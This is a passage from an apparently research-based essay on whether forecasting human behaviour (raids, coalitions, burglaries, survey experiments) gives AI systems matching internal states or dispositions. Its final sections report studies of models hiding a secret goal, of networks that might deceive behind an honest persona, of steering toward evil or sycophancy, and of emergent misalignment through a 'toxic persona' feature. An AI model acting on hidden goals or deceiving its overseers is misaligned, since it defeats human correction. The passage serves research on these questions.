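Blair, Blattman and Hartman (2014), in *Predicting Local Violence*, carried out the kind of test that the Nyangatom study lacks. They surveyed 242 towns and villages in Liberia, which had been through two civil wars between 1989 and 2003. They recorded whether any of seven kinds of violence, including murder, fights between tribes and trials by ordeal, had occurred in each place in the past year, and measured 56 possible risk factors. They trained four types of model to predict violence in 2010 from conditions in 2008. They then used the models to forecast violence in 2012 from conditions in 2010, and published the forecasts before collecting the 2012 data.

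One model was a lasso, a regression that penalises complexity and so reduces the weights of weak factors to zero. It kept five of the 56 factors: whether ethnic minorities were in the town's leadership, the town's population, the share of residents who thought other tribes were violent, the share who belonged to the largest ethnic group, and the share who contributed to public facilities. With these it predicted violence in 88% of the places that turned violent in 2012.

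It did so by issuing about 191 warnings, which covered 35 of the 40 places that turned violent. About 18% of the warnings were correct, but nearly 17% of all the places turned violent, so a warning by itself gave the police very little information. The absence of a warning was more informative, since only about one in ten of the remaining places turned violent. Overall accuracy was 33% for the lasso and between 45% and 54% for the other three models. Predicting peace everywhere would have been right 83% of the time but would have missed every outbreak. Blair and colleagues accepted the low accuracy deliberately, because they thought a missed outbreak could be far worse than a false alarm.

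A better measure of the lasso's skill is how often it assigned a higher risk to a place that turned violent than to one that stayed peaceful, because this doesn't depend on the threshold for issuing a warning. It did so 65% of the time, a real but modest improvement on the 50% expected from guessing. The model achieved this while refugees were returning, United Nations troops were leaving and a presidential election took place. The corresponding figure in the team's simulated forecasts for 2010 had been only 58%. A model with five factors and no account of anyone's motives can therefore retain some skill under some distribution shift.

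An even simpler rule is to expect violence wherever the previous survey recorded it. In 2012 this rule identified only 38% of the violent places, but about 36% of its warnings were correct, twice the lasso's rate.

Mittermaier and Gottwick (2026), in *The Role of Theory in Conflict Prediction*, tested how much theories about the causes of violence improve forecasts that already use a detailed history of it. They divided West Africa into squares about 55 kilometres across and forecast whether each would see communal violence, such as clashes between farmers and herders, in each quarter of 2020. Some versions of the model included environmental factors, such as rainfall and soil moisture, and others included factors related to government, such as trust in local leaders. Both sets of factors improved on a basic model that had only population density and night-time lights. But once the team added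 past conflict in and around each square, neither set noticeably improved the forecasts. The scores often varied more between repeated runs of the same model than between models with different sets of factors.

Drought and distrust may still matter. Mittermaier and Gottwick argue that the record of past violence already reflects the effects of both, so measuring them again adds little. A forecaster can thus use the effects of a cause without representing the cause. Mittermaier and Gottwick also found that the full model did use both kinds of explanation and relied more on government than on the environment.

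The Liberian study is a partial exception, because past violence was not among the ten strongest predictors in any of its models. But those models had only one earlier survey, taken two years before the outcome, whereas the West African model had a running record of recent and nearby attacks.

### Which parties will govern

Forecasting a political coalition looks much harder than forecasting unrest, because party leaders negotiate in private and there are many possible outcomes. Eight parties can form 255 combinations, so a random guess would be right 0.4% of the time. But a forecaster that always names the outgoing coalition will often be right. Martin and Stevenson (2010) report from their earlier research that outgoing coalitions returned straight to office about 35% of the time.

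Ordinary voters also seem to use shortcuts. Fortunato, Lee and Stevenson (2026), in *Can (and do) Voters Use Simple Mental Models to Forecast Cabinet Composition?*, ran experiments in ten parliamentary democracies and found that voters could forecast coalitions reasonably well from a few simple cues. These voters had not sat in on any negotiations and didn't need to imagine them in detail.

Political scientists usually make the comparison with a regression called conditional logit. It gives each possible coalition k a score, Sₖ, based on facts such as how far apart its parties are and whether it was the outgoing government, and turns the scores into probabilities:

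P(k) = exp(Sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ)

The denominator sums over all possible coalitions, so the probabilities add up to one. The calculation doesn't simulate anyone making an offer or breaking a promise.

The formula assumes that the relative odds of any two coalitions stay the same whatever other options exist, which can mislead when circumstances change. Suppose it gives Red and Green a 40% chance of governing together, Blue and Yellow 40%, and Red and White 20%. Then Green announces that it will not join any government. Blue and Yellow were twice as likely as Red and White, so the formula keeps that ratio and gives them 67% and 33%. But if Red was certain to turn to White as its second choice, the correct figures would be 40% for Blue and Yellow and 60% for Red and White, so the formula would favour the less likely coalition even if the original forecasts were accurate.

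*New Empirical Strategies for the Study of Parliamentary Government Formation* (2017) relaxes this assumption by letting the weights behind the scores vary between cases. It also shows that researchers' earlier test of the assumption was biased towards finding nothing wrong.

Another option is to model the bargaining itself. *Empirical Analyses of Government Formation and Stability* (de Marchi and Laver, 2023) uses an AI algorithm and an agent-based model, which simulates interactions between separate software agents, to predict which cabinets form, which parties join them and how long they last, in cases held back for testing. Unlike the regression, which forecasts the same event, an agent-based model of bargaining contains something like the process it forecasts. A functionalist might say that running it carries out part of the calculation behind a coalition.

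### Where the burglar returns and whom an attacker picks

Crime tends to follow crime, and Blair and colleagues note that most research on forecasting crime in Western cities relies on this pattern. After a burglary, for example, the same house and those near it face a higher risk for a while. Seismologists had already developed equations for a similar pattern, in which an earthquake raises the chance of more earthquakes nearby. In 2011 George Mohler and colleagues applied this kind of model, called a *self-exciting* model, to burglaries in Los Angeles.

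In its simplest form, for a single street, the model is

λ(t) = μ + Σ k ω exp(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where λ is the expected number of burglaries per week at time t, μ is the street's usual rate, and the sum runs over all its past burglaries, which happened at times tᵢ. Each burglary leads on average to k more, and ω determines how fast the extra risk fades.

If a street's usual rate is 0.02 burglaries per week, k is 0.3 and ω is 0.5, the chance of at least one burglary in an ordinary week is about 2%. Immediately after a burglary, the rate jumps to 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.17 per week and then starts to fall. The expected number of burglaries over the following week is 0.02 + 0.3 × (1 − e^−0.5), or about 0.14, which gives a 13% chance of at least one more. After four quiet weeks, the rate is down to 0.04 per week, and after twelve it is almost back to normal. A police force that knew these three numbers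 and the dates of past burglaries could send patrols to the right streets, at least while the pattern lasted.

The pattern could have several causes. The burglar may come back because he now knows the layout, or he may have told a friend where the television is. Someone passing may see the broken lock and go in. The house may also have been an easy target all along, in which case the first burglary revealed the risk without raising it. The formula gives the same forecast in every case and, like the seismologists' version, contains nothing that resembles a choice.

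Choosing a person to attack depends partly on simple visible cues. In 1981, Betty Grayson and Morris Stein showed prisoners convicted of assault silent films of people walking in New York and asked how easy each would be to attack. The walkers whom prisoners rated as easy targets tended to move differently from the others, for example by taking unusually long or short steps and lifting their feet rather than swinging them. A camera and a program could measure these features without representing what an attack is. However, the study compared the walkers' movements with prisoners' opinions and did not track whether any of the walkers were later attacked.

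Angela Book and colleagues came closer to testing accuracy. In 2013 they asked prisoners to watch people walk and judge how vulnerable they were, then compared the judgements with whether those people said they had been victims. Prisoners with higher psychopathy scores were more accurate. An earlier experiment with male students, which Book also worked on, found a similar link between accuracy and psychopathic traits.

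This is some evidence that foreseeing an attack is connected to being disposed to carry one out, but it doesn't show that the skill creates the disposition. Someone who already wants to exploit people has more reason to notice who looks vulnerable, and may have had more practice. A program that measured people's steps would have acquired the skill differently.

### When someone changes the conditions

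A defender of step 2 can reply that these models succeed only because nobody interferes with the causes. If the owner of the burgled house fits a better lock, the chance of another break-in may fall sharply or hardly at all, depending on why burglars come back, but the self-exciting formula still gives 13%. To do better, a forecaster needs some representation of how burglars get in and what brings them back.

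A more serious example comes from the Liberian study, where the strongest predictor of more violence in a town was having ethnic minorities in its leadership. Blair and colleagues suggest that past conflict may have led towns to share power in this way and may also lead to later violence. If so, a government that responded by removing minorities from town councils would not address the cause, and it could make matters worse if their presence had been keeping the peace. The model is useful for estimating P(violence | shared power), but a government considering this change needs P(violence | do(shared power)).

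Even when nobody is deliberately interfering, models that rely on past violence also can't foresee the first outbreak in a place that has always been peaceful. Mittermaier and Gottwick point out this limitation and think broader models might pick up warning signs. In their comparison, theories of conflict added almost nothing to the average score, but most of that score comes from places where violence recurs. The places where knowing the causes would help most are too rare to affect the average much.

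These failures are consistent with the theorem that an agent that can adapt to enough distribution shifts must have learned a causal model. But a causal model of a raid doesn't have to include the raiders' deliberation. If the headman across the river wins over the best-connected man among the raiders, a forecaster may only need to know who recruits whom. If the elders offer cattle as compensation, the forecaster needs to know whether the raiders will accept, which it could have learned from earlier quarrels as a fact about them.

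Deliberation matters when the change affects the men's behaviour through what they think and the record contains nothing similar. Suppose a rumour spreads that the leader has been secretly selling stolen cattle back to their owners. To forecast whether his cousins will still follow him, the system has to connect the rumour with their beliefs about him and what they wanted from the raid. It could use a theory of how people respond to betrayal, or it could reason as the cousins would. The equations for raids, burglaries and coalitions have no term for a rumour. A language model can at least read one, but that leaves the question of how its network uses it.

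## What trained neural networks contain when they predict well

The builders of a burglary model can explain every number in it, but a trained network may have billions of adjustable connections, and nobody chose what any of them should represent. Theorems about predictors don't settle what such a network contains, so researchers have trained networks on processes they fully understand, such as board games and planetary orbits, and compared what the networks learned with how those processes work.

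### A board inside a list of moves

In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT on records of Othello. In this game, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board and capture each other's discs by trapping them between their own. Each record listed only the squares where the players had placed discs. The network had to predict the next square without being given the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to choose legal moves almost every time.

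Whether a move is legal depends on the colours of the discs on the board, which change as players capture them. Li's team trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify whether each square was black, white or empty from the network's internal activity partway through a game. The probes were right about the great majority of squares, but did far worse on a network with random connections.

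A probe can also find information that the network never uses. To check for this, the team altered the network's internal activity until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour. The network then mostly predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have led to that board.

The Othello result is good evidence for step 2 in a simple case. If a network trained only on records of who visited whom turned out to contain a map of a village's alliances, and editing the map changed its raid forecasts to match, it would be hard to deny that the network had a working model of the alliances. But Othello is much easier to model than a village, because its rules are short and strict and the list of moves completely determines the board.

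### Beliefs about a hidden state

A forecaster of people has to deal with moods and plans that it can't observe. In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues studied networks trained on processes with hidden states. Suppose the raiders' leader is either angry or calm, and his mood lasts until the next night with probability 0.9. His men drum with probability 0.8 when he is angry and 0.2 when he is calm. A listener who starts with no idea of his mood and then hears drums should put the probability of anger at 0.8. By the next night this has slipped to 0.74, because his mood may have changed. If that night is quiet, the probability falls to

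0.74 × 0.2 / (0.74 × 0.2 + 0.26 × 0.8) ≈ 0.42

This one number contains everything in the record that helps to forecast the drumming. If a process has three hidden states, the listener's beliefs correspond to a point in a triangle with one corner for each state, and the points for all possible records can form a fractal. Shai and colleagues worked out this fractal for one such process, then trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the process's output. A linear map from the network's internal activity reproduced the fractal.

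The team also found that a network's activity can distinguish between beliefs that give the same probabilities for the next symbol but different ones for later symbols, even though the networks were trained only to predict the next symbol. The theory of causal states requires an optimal predictor to make this distinction.

The leader is always either angry or calm. The number 0.42 describes what a listener should believe about him and isn't a copy of anything in him. A network that tracks such numbers comes close to satisfying step 2, but this doesn't support step 3.

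### Accurate orbits and a nonsensical law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) reached a much less favourable result with planets. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position in systems it was not trained on.

The question was whether the network had learned more than the kind of knowledge Johannes Kepler had in the 17th century. Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where they will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. His laws also apply to problems besides orbits.

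To find out, Vafa and colleagues examined the network's *inductive bias*, meaning the kind of pattern a learner tends to assume when it has seen only a few examples. Their method, the inductive bias probe, is easiest to follow for Othello:

1. The researchers choose a world model to test for. In Othello this is the board, so two lists of moves count as the same state if they lead to the same board.
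2. They give each board a label of 0 or 1 at random, and label 100 partial games accordingly.
3. They fine-tune a copy of the network on these games, which means training it a little further, and let it predict the labels of other games.
4. They repeat this with 100 sets of random labels, starting from the original network each time.
5. They check whether the network tends to give the same label to lists that lead to the same board, and different labels to lists that lead to different boards.

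Because the labels are random, the probe measures how the network generalises, not whether individual predictions are right. If the network organises games by their boards, it will treat two move sequences that lead to the same board alike, whatever the labels are.

For planets, the researchers used labels calculated from the masses, relative positions and velocities that determine an orbit in Newton's physics. The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

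They also tested directly whether the network had learned the law of gravity. They fine-tuned it to output the size of the force on a planet and then used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in all five samples, so the task was possible.

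In a smaller test, Vafa and colleagues gave three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a planet's positions and ten of its 450 force values, without saying that the values were forces. The models' estimates of the remaining values were mostly poor. The models had been trained on a great deal of text about physics and could presumably have stated Newton's law, but they didn't apply it.

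### How much of the board a network needs

The inductive bias probe also gave poor results for Othello, which seems to conflict with the work on Othello-GPT. Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network on 20 million games, and each chose a legal move more than 99% of the time. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no earlier training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84.

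Part of the explanation is that many different boards allow the same next moves. The networks were especially likely to give two boards the same label when their legal moves matched. When the researchers fine-tuned one network to output the whole board, its boards often had some discs wrong but still allowed the correct set of legal moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network recovers "enough of" the board to determine the legal next moves. They also cite other researchers' analysis, which found that Othello-GPT uses a collection of rules of thumb.

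The two lines of work are compatible. Li's team showed that a network can contain information about the board and use it to choose legal moves. Vafa's team ran a more demanding test of whether a network would also rely on the board when learning something new. Their results weren't entirely negative, since earlier training on Othello raised the transformer's accuracy from 75% to 96% when it was taught to judge which colour had more discs on the board.

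A model that forecasts raids could similarly contain only enough information about a quarrel to predict whether a village will raid tonight. It might not distinguish a village at peace from one waiting for the river to fall before it attacks, since neither will raid tonight. It might then fail to predict which village would accept an offer of cattle.

### What makes a network learn the mechanism

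Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated why the orbit network had missed Newton's law. One reason was that Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate symbol, like a word. The network therefore had to learn from training which intervals were close together. It learned this only roughly, which made it hard to calculate the distances that gravity depends on.

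Liu, Sanborn and colleagues instead used ordinary numbers for the coordinates. Small errors in one predicted position then affected the next, and the predicted planet could fall into the sun or fly off into space. Adding random noise to the positions during training made the network better at recovering from these errors. With the right amount of noise, it predicted more accurately than the networks that used symbols.

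But the network still hadn't learned Newton's law. When it could see up to 100 past positions, it learned something closer to Kepler's method. Probes could recover the dimensions of the ellipse from the network's internal activity with an R² of about 0.998 (1 is a perfect fit), but the force with only about 0.9. When the network could see only the last two positions, probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the dimensions of the ellipse with about 0.9.

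Two positions are enough for Newton's method. If the sun is at the origin and the time step Δt is short, the next position is approximately

r_next ≈ 2r_now − r_before − GM (r_now / |r_now|³) Δt²

where M is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last pulls it towards the sun. Take a planet on a circle of radius 1, with GM = 1 and a time step of 0.2. If it was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0), a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The sun's pull reduces the first coordinate by 0.04, which puts the planet at (0.980, 0.199), back on the circle.

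The network that fitted ellipses was more accurate over long periods, because using many past positions makes it less sensitive to errors in any one of them. An engineer who chose by accuracy would therefore pick the network that relied less on the mechanism. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues expect the force-based network to cope better with truly new situations, but they present this as speculation and didn't test it. Their evidence comes from probes, which show that a network contains information about the force but not that it uses it.

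The village forecaster could face the same choice. With ten years of raid dates, it might do best by continuing the pattern, but with only today's and yesterday's events, it would have to work from who is quarrelling with whom. Similarly, in the West African conflict forecasts, information about the causes of violence added little to a detailed record of past violence.

The orbit network failed to learn the force law when it received its data as separate symbols and could look back over a long stretch of them. Language models also work under these conditions, which is a reason for caution about step 2. The network's failure isn't evidence about how language models predict people, however, because stories and conversations contain far more varied information than a list of positions.

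### Predicting the results of experiments on people

Human behaviour has no equivalent of Newton's law, so researchers can't compare a network's internals with the true mechanism in the same way. Most studies measure only how well the predictions match people's behaviour.

*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) is one of the largest such studies, covering 70 survey experiments from the United States with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. In a typical experiment, some people read a message about climate policy, others don't, and researchers compare the two groups' support for the policy. The team had the language model GPT-4 simulate the answers of people with various backgrounds in each group, then calculated the effect from the difference between groups. Many of the experiments were published after GPT-4's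 training data ends, so it couldn't have memorised those results.

The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects. *AI Forecasting*, an earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, used a slightly different dataset and reported a correlation of 0.85, as good as or better than human forecasters. However, the economist Steve Bickley points out that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones, so if a message raised support by three percentage points, the model might predict six. *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, an article in the German newspaper taz, reports that human forecasters exaggerate in the same way, and that GPT-4's accuracy fell considerably on 15 large studies that included field experiments.

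This research tests only accuracy. The researchers told GPT-4 to simulate people, but that doesn't show it reached its answers by working through anyone's reasoning. It might instead have learned which kinds of message usually persuade which kinds of people.

The study shows how prediction can create a harmful capability without the matching disposition. The team asked GPT-4 to identify social media posts that would make people less willing to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley notes that a model may refuse to write such posts but still help someone choose the most effective ones from an existing set.

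Correct predictions can also make a model look more accurate than it is if nobody checks for false alarms. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) discusses a test by Cui and colleagues on 156 published experiments. Language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects that the original studies had found, but they also produced a significant effect in up to 83% of the cases where the original studies had found none.

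Predicting a particular person is a different task from predicting an average. Hullman and colleagues describe a study in which Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 people and built an AI agent from each interview. On a standard social survey, the agents predicted people's answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. The researchers used this comparison because people don't always answer a survey the same way twice. However, *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports a later study which found that such "digital twins" do not yet replicate the views of the people they represent.

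### Comparing 45 models on the same questions

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, compared 45 language models on 20 datasets of human answers. The datasets cover moral dilemmas, gambles, political opinions, personality tests and other tasks. For each question, a model has to predict what share of a group will choose each answer. Its score is

S = 100 × (1 − Σ|Pᵢ − Qᵢ| / Σ|Pᵢ − Uᵢ|)

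where P is the real division of answers, Q is the model's prediction and U is an equal split. For example, suppose 70% of people would divert a train to save lives and 30% wouldn't. A prediction of 60% and 40% halves the error of an equal split and scores 50. A prediction of 95% and 5% has the majority right but scores −25, because it is further from the truth than an equal split.

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80. GPT-4.1 scored 34.55, DeepSeek-R1 scored 34.52, and most of the 45 models scored below 20. Even leading models did worse than an equal split on some datasets, including one on moral dilemmas and one that measures Machiavellian attitudes. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and scores rose steadily with model size, so later systems may do better. However, Hu and colleagues report the same best score in the version of their paper accepted for a 2026 conference.

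Across eight models, the scores had a correlation of 0.939 with results on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, but only 0.48 with results on a test of advanced mathematics. Eight models are too few for a precise comparison. The 95% confidence intervals are about 0.69 to 0.99 for MMLU-Pro and −0.34 to 0.89 for the mathematics test, so the true correlations may not differ much.

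The correlation with MMLU-Pro suggests that the ability to predict people improves along with general knowledge. If so, developers may produce better predictors of human conflict without trying to. But the correlation does not show how the models make their predictions. A model with more knowledge might have a better theory of human motives, or its training data might have included more survey results.

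In one of two other tests, Hu and colleagues gave models more opportunity to reason before answering. This hardly helped. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.51 to 39.46. If models predicted people's decisions by working through them in writing, extra reasoning should have improved the results, although a model could still do something similar within its network without writing it down.

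They also compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions. Post-training improved predictions on questions where most people agree, but worsened them where opinion is widely divided. This is probably because post-training teaches a model to favour a single good answer. To predict a divided group, the model must assign substantial probability to answers it would be unlikely to give itself, so its own habits can interfere with its predictions.

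### A model trained on psychology experiments

In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues tried to improve predictions of human behaviour by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model from Meta, on data from 160 psychology experiments. In these experiments, over 60,000 people made more than ten million choices. The researchers called the resulting model Centaur and claimed that it could predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment that can be described in ordinary language.

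Hullman and colleagues describe how Binz's team measured Centaur's accuracy on people and experiments it hadn't trained on, and also had it play through whole experiments by itself, with each choice depending on its own earlier ones. The second test checks whether Centaur is a good generative model, which accuracy on one choice at a time can't establish. The team also used Centaur's internal activity to predict brain scans of people doing psychological tasks.

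The brain scans come closest to testing how Centaur makes its predictions, but they are limited in the same way as probes. If both the brain and the network encode how much money is at stake, a researcher can use activity in one to predict activity in the other, even if they use that information quite differently.

Hullman and colleagues use Centaur as an example of how far researchers extend claims based on a limited set of tests. They argue that a model that closely matches people in some experiments may still make systematic errors in others. SimBench tests this, because its questions differ greatly from the experiments used to train Centaur. Centaur scored 8.54, better than its base model. But a version of the base model with ordinary post-training and no special training on psychology experiments scored 16.56.

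Centaur did have an advantage on questions that divide people, because its training had preserved the base model's ability to predict a wide spread of answers. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, by Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, reports better results from a similar approach. They trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 social science experiments, and their best model, Socrates-Qwen-14B, improved by 36% at matching people's answers in studies that were not in its training data. This shows that what the model learned applies beyond the training experiments, but because the test again measures accuracy, it doesn't show whether the model learned the causes of people's answers.

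### Errors that reveal the route

Two methods that give the same correct predictions may make different mistakes. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses such differences to investigate how language models predict choices between gambles. It tests Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o on 9,831 problems from a large dataset of human decisions.

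A standard rule for such problems is to choose the gamble with the highest expected value, found by multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding up the results. An even chance of $90 has an expected value of $45, so under the rule it beats a sure $40, whereas many people would take the sure money. Across the whole dataset, people's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with this rule. When the models reasoned in writing before predicting what people would choose, GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule but only 0.61 with people's actual choices. The highest correlation with people's choices for any model was 0.64, from GPT-4 Turbo.

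The models that reasoned in writing seem mostly to have worked out the best choice and assumed that people would make it. When asked to predict the choices of monkeys instead, GPT-4o gave answers that were less rational and closer to people's actual choices.

When GPT-4 Turbo answered without written reasoning, its errors were different. The researchers fitted 18 theories of decision-making to its answers, and the closest fit was a mixture of two methods, one that took account of the probabilities and another that ignored them. A 1% chance of $500 has an expected value of $5, but a forecaster that ignores the probabilities and treats winning and losing as equally likely would value it at $250. Fitting theories in this way tests how the model reaches its predictions as well as how accurate they are, although it does so by comparing patterns of answers, without examining the model's internal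 workings.

The models were much better at inferring a person's preferences from a choice. On 47 such problems, GPT-4o's inferences correlated with people's at 0.97. Liu, Geng and colleagues attribute this to people also overestimating how rational others are. On this task, at least, the model resembles a person judging other people more than it resembles the person making the choice. GPT-4's exaggerated predictions of experimental effects are consistent with this, since human forecasters exaggerate them too.

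This weakens the inference from step 1 to step 2. Human writing contains people's theories about one another as well as records of what they did, and a model can learn those theories, including their mistakes. A forecaster that had learned from stories about raids might expect every insult to lead to revenge because the storytellers expected it. But these models date from 2024, and newer ones may make different errors.

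### Predicting routines with short programs

Researchers can also build a system so that they can see how it makes its predictions. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents ROTE, which predicts people's actions by inferring the routine they are following. ROTE takes someone's first few actions and has a language model write many short programs that could explain them, such as "walk round the edge clockwise" or "collect the green blocks". It then weights the programs by how well they fit those actions and runs the most likely ones to predict what the person will do next.

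ROTE weighs the programs using Bayes' rule. It gives the action a program predicts a probability of 1 − ε and divides the remaining ε among the other actions, in case the person makes a mistake. With six possible actions and an ε of 0.1, a correct prediction counts as 0.9 and a wrong one as 0.02. Suppose two programs start out equally likely, and after five actions one has been right every time and the other has been wrong twice. The second program's weight is then (0.02/0.9)², or about 1/2,000, of the first's, so ROTE relies almost entirely on the first.

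Jha and colleagues tested ROTE on people moving around a simple grid and transporting coloured blocks, using DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite to write the programs. ROTE predicted their next actions about as well as other people did, and better than rival methods, including one that inferred goals and beliefs. When the researchers moved computer-controlled characters to a new grid, ROTE could reuse its existing programs, less accurately than before but still better than the alternatives.

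This tests both how accurate the predictions are and how the system reaches them, because anyone can read the programs and check whether they still work in new surroundings. It also gives step 3 some narrow support. If someone patrols by turning right at every corner, and ROTE predicts this by running a program that turns right at every corner, the system carries out the same routine in simulation. But the program contains nothing about why the person is patrolling, so it could equally describe a guard or a raider looking for a way in.

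ROTE's success also depends on what the participants were doing. Jha and colleagues asked ten people to act out ten set routines, which suits a method that looks for routines. Human predictors still did better than ROTE on some tasks, such as foreseeing that a player would move all the pink blocks into a corner. The most rigid kind of program also predicted people less well than a more flexible one. ROTE may find no routine in a less scripted decision, such as a cousin's choice about whether to follow a leader who has betrayed him.

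## Whether language models use the same internal states for others' conduct and their own

Researchers can't see which routine a language model follows by reading it, as they can with one of ROTE's programs, but they can record its internal activity while it writes about a cruel man and while it answers a user cruelly, and then compare the two. If the activity matches, predicting cruelty and being cruel share some internal states, which would give step 3 some support. A match would also make step 4 more plausible, because a small change might be enough to make a state that the model uses to describe other people control its own replies.

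### A stock of characters

Marks and colleagues expect considerable overlap between the internal states a language model uses for others' conduct and those it uses for its own. In their persona selection model, post-training draws the Assistant from the characters the network can already write as, including real people, fictional villains and AI systems from films. The Assistant therefore keeps some of these characters' traits.

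Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4, a model from the AI company Anthropic, the start of a private thought in which the Assistant reminds itself not to reveal its secret goal. The model continued the thought by saying that the goal was to make paperclips. Stories about AI takeover often use this goal, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training encouraged it. The network seems to have supplied the kind of secret that an AI character would have.

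Reusing characters is also an easy way for a network to meet the demands of post-training. To predict human writing, it had to learn how people pursue different goals in different situations. Post-training consists almost entirely of conversations and favours replies that a knowledgeable, well-meaning person might give, so a suitable character is already available. Training also tends to adapt what a network already contains, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different uses in different animals.

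This reasoning assumes that post-training changes the network fairly little. Networks that start with random connections have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without seeing a human game, so goal-directed behaviour can develop with no character to copy. The evidence on language models is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, and another in which small models apparently learned to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch. They think much more post-training could produce systems that resemble characters less, but they didn't notice their model becoming a worse guide during 2025, when developers increased post-training substantially.

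### What might act besides the character

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant's traits explain everything an AI assistant does. They describe a range of views:

- On the *operating system* view, the network is a neutral engine and only the characters have goals. Post-training may add simple devices such as a content filter, but nothing that pursues aims of its own.
- On the *shoggoth* view, which takes its name from a tentacled monster in horror fiction, the network itself has alien goals. It wears the Assistant as a mask and could take the mask off.
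- On the *router* view, a simple mechanism chooses which character to play. If developers rewarded a model for keeping users engaged, this mechanism might switch characters until one held the user's attention, even if no character wanted that.
- On the *actor* view, another human-like character plays the Assistant. A faithful actor would make no difference to the Assistant's conduct, but an unfaithful one might distort it for its own purposes.
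- On the *author* view, the network writes a whole story in which the Assistant is one character. The plot might corrupt an Assistant who had no such intention at the start.

These views have different consequences for step 4. If the operating system view is right, developers can find out whether a system is disposed to plot by studying the Assistant. On the router view, the system could deceive people even if every character was honest, so developers who studied only the characters could miss it. Suppose a network can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to answer those questions as Bob. The system as a whole would then be hiding what it knows, even though Bob would be telling the truth.

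Some behaviour counts against the most extreme form of the shoggoth view. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat format, it continued the text as if the line came from a data file, as a base model might, instead of writing a poem. A network with constant goals of its own would presumably show some sign of them outside conversations too, but Marks and colleagues usually see none. They don't think such observations show which of the remaining views is correct.

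### Directions for character traits

A network's activity at any point is a long list of numbers, so researchers can treat it as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated method for finding the direction in that space that corresponds to a trait. Given a description of a trait such as "evil", a program writes prompts that bring out the trait and others that bring out its opposite. The researchers record the network's activity during both sets of replies and subtract one average from the other:

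v = average activity in evil replies − average activity in other replies

To check that v affects behaviour, they added some of it to the network's activity while the model answered an unrelated question, a method called *steering*. When they steered with the "evil" direction, the model talked about unethical acts. Steering with a sycophancy direction made it flatter the user, and steering with a hallucination direction made it invent facts. The "evil" direction also tended to become active just before the model gave an evil reply, so developers could use it as a warning. The experiments used two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

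The researchers extracted these directions from the model's own replies, so steering alone doesn't show that the model uses them to represent other people. But Marks and colleagues report that researchers could break the "evil" direction down into smaller components for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, and that these components are also active when the model processes text containing such content.

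A 2025 study of OpenAI's GPT-4o by Wang and colleagues more directly links how a model represents others' conduct to how it behaves itself. The study examined *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave badly in many others. Wang's team separated the network's activity into simpler patterns, called features. They named the feature that most strongly controlled the misaligned behaviour the "toxic persona". Strengthening it increased the bad behaviour, and weakening it reduced the behaviour. The same feature is active when the network reads quotations from morally questionable characters.

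This is some of the best evidence for a limited version of step 3, since GPT-4o has a state involved both in reading a villain's words and in behaving like a villain. But ordinary GPT-4o can read such quotations without becoming malicious. A shared representation of cruelty makes the model tend to be cruel only when something activates it for the model's own conduct, as the extra training did here. The village forecaster might likewise represent the leader's spite with a state that could make its own messages spiteful, yet use that state only to predict the leader.

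Researchers may also be overestimating how much is shared. Marks and colleagues warn that states carried over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than states that post-training creates, so current methods would tend to miss the new ones. One study they cite found that under 1% of the features it examined were specific to the post-trained model. Across such studies, the new features often relate to refusals, false information, questions about the model's emotions and the markers that separate turns in a conversation. Several of these rare features directly concern how the Assistant behaves.

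### Emotions in stories and in replies

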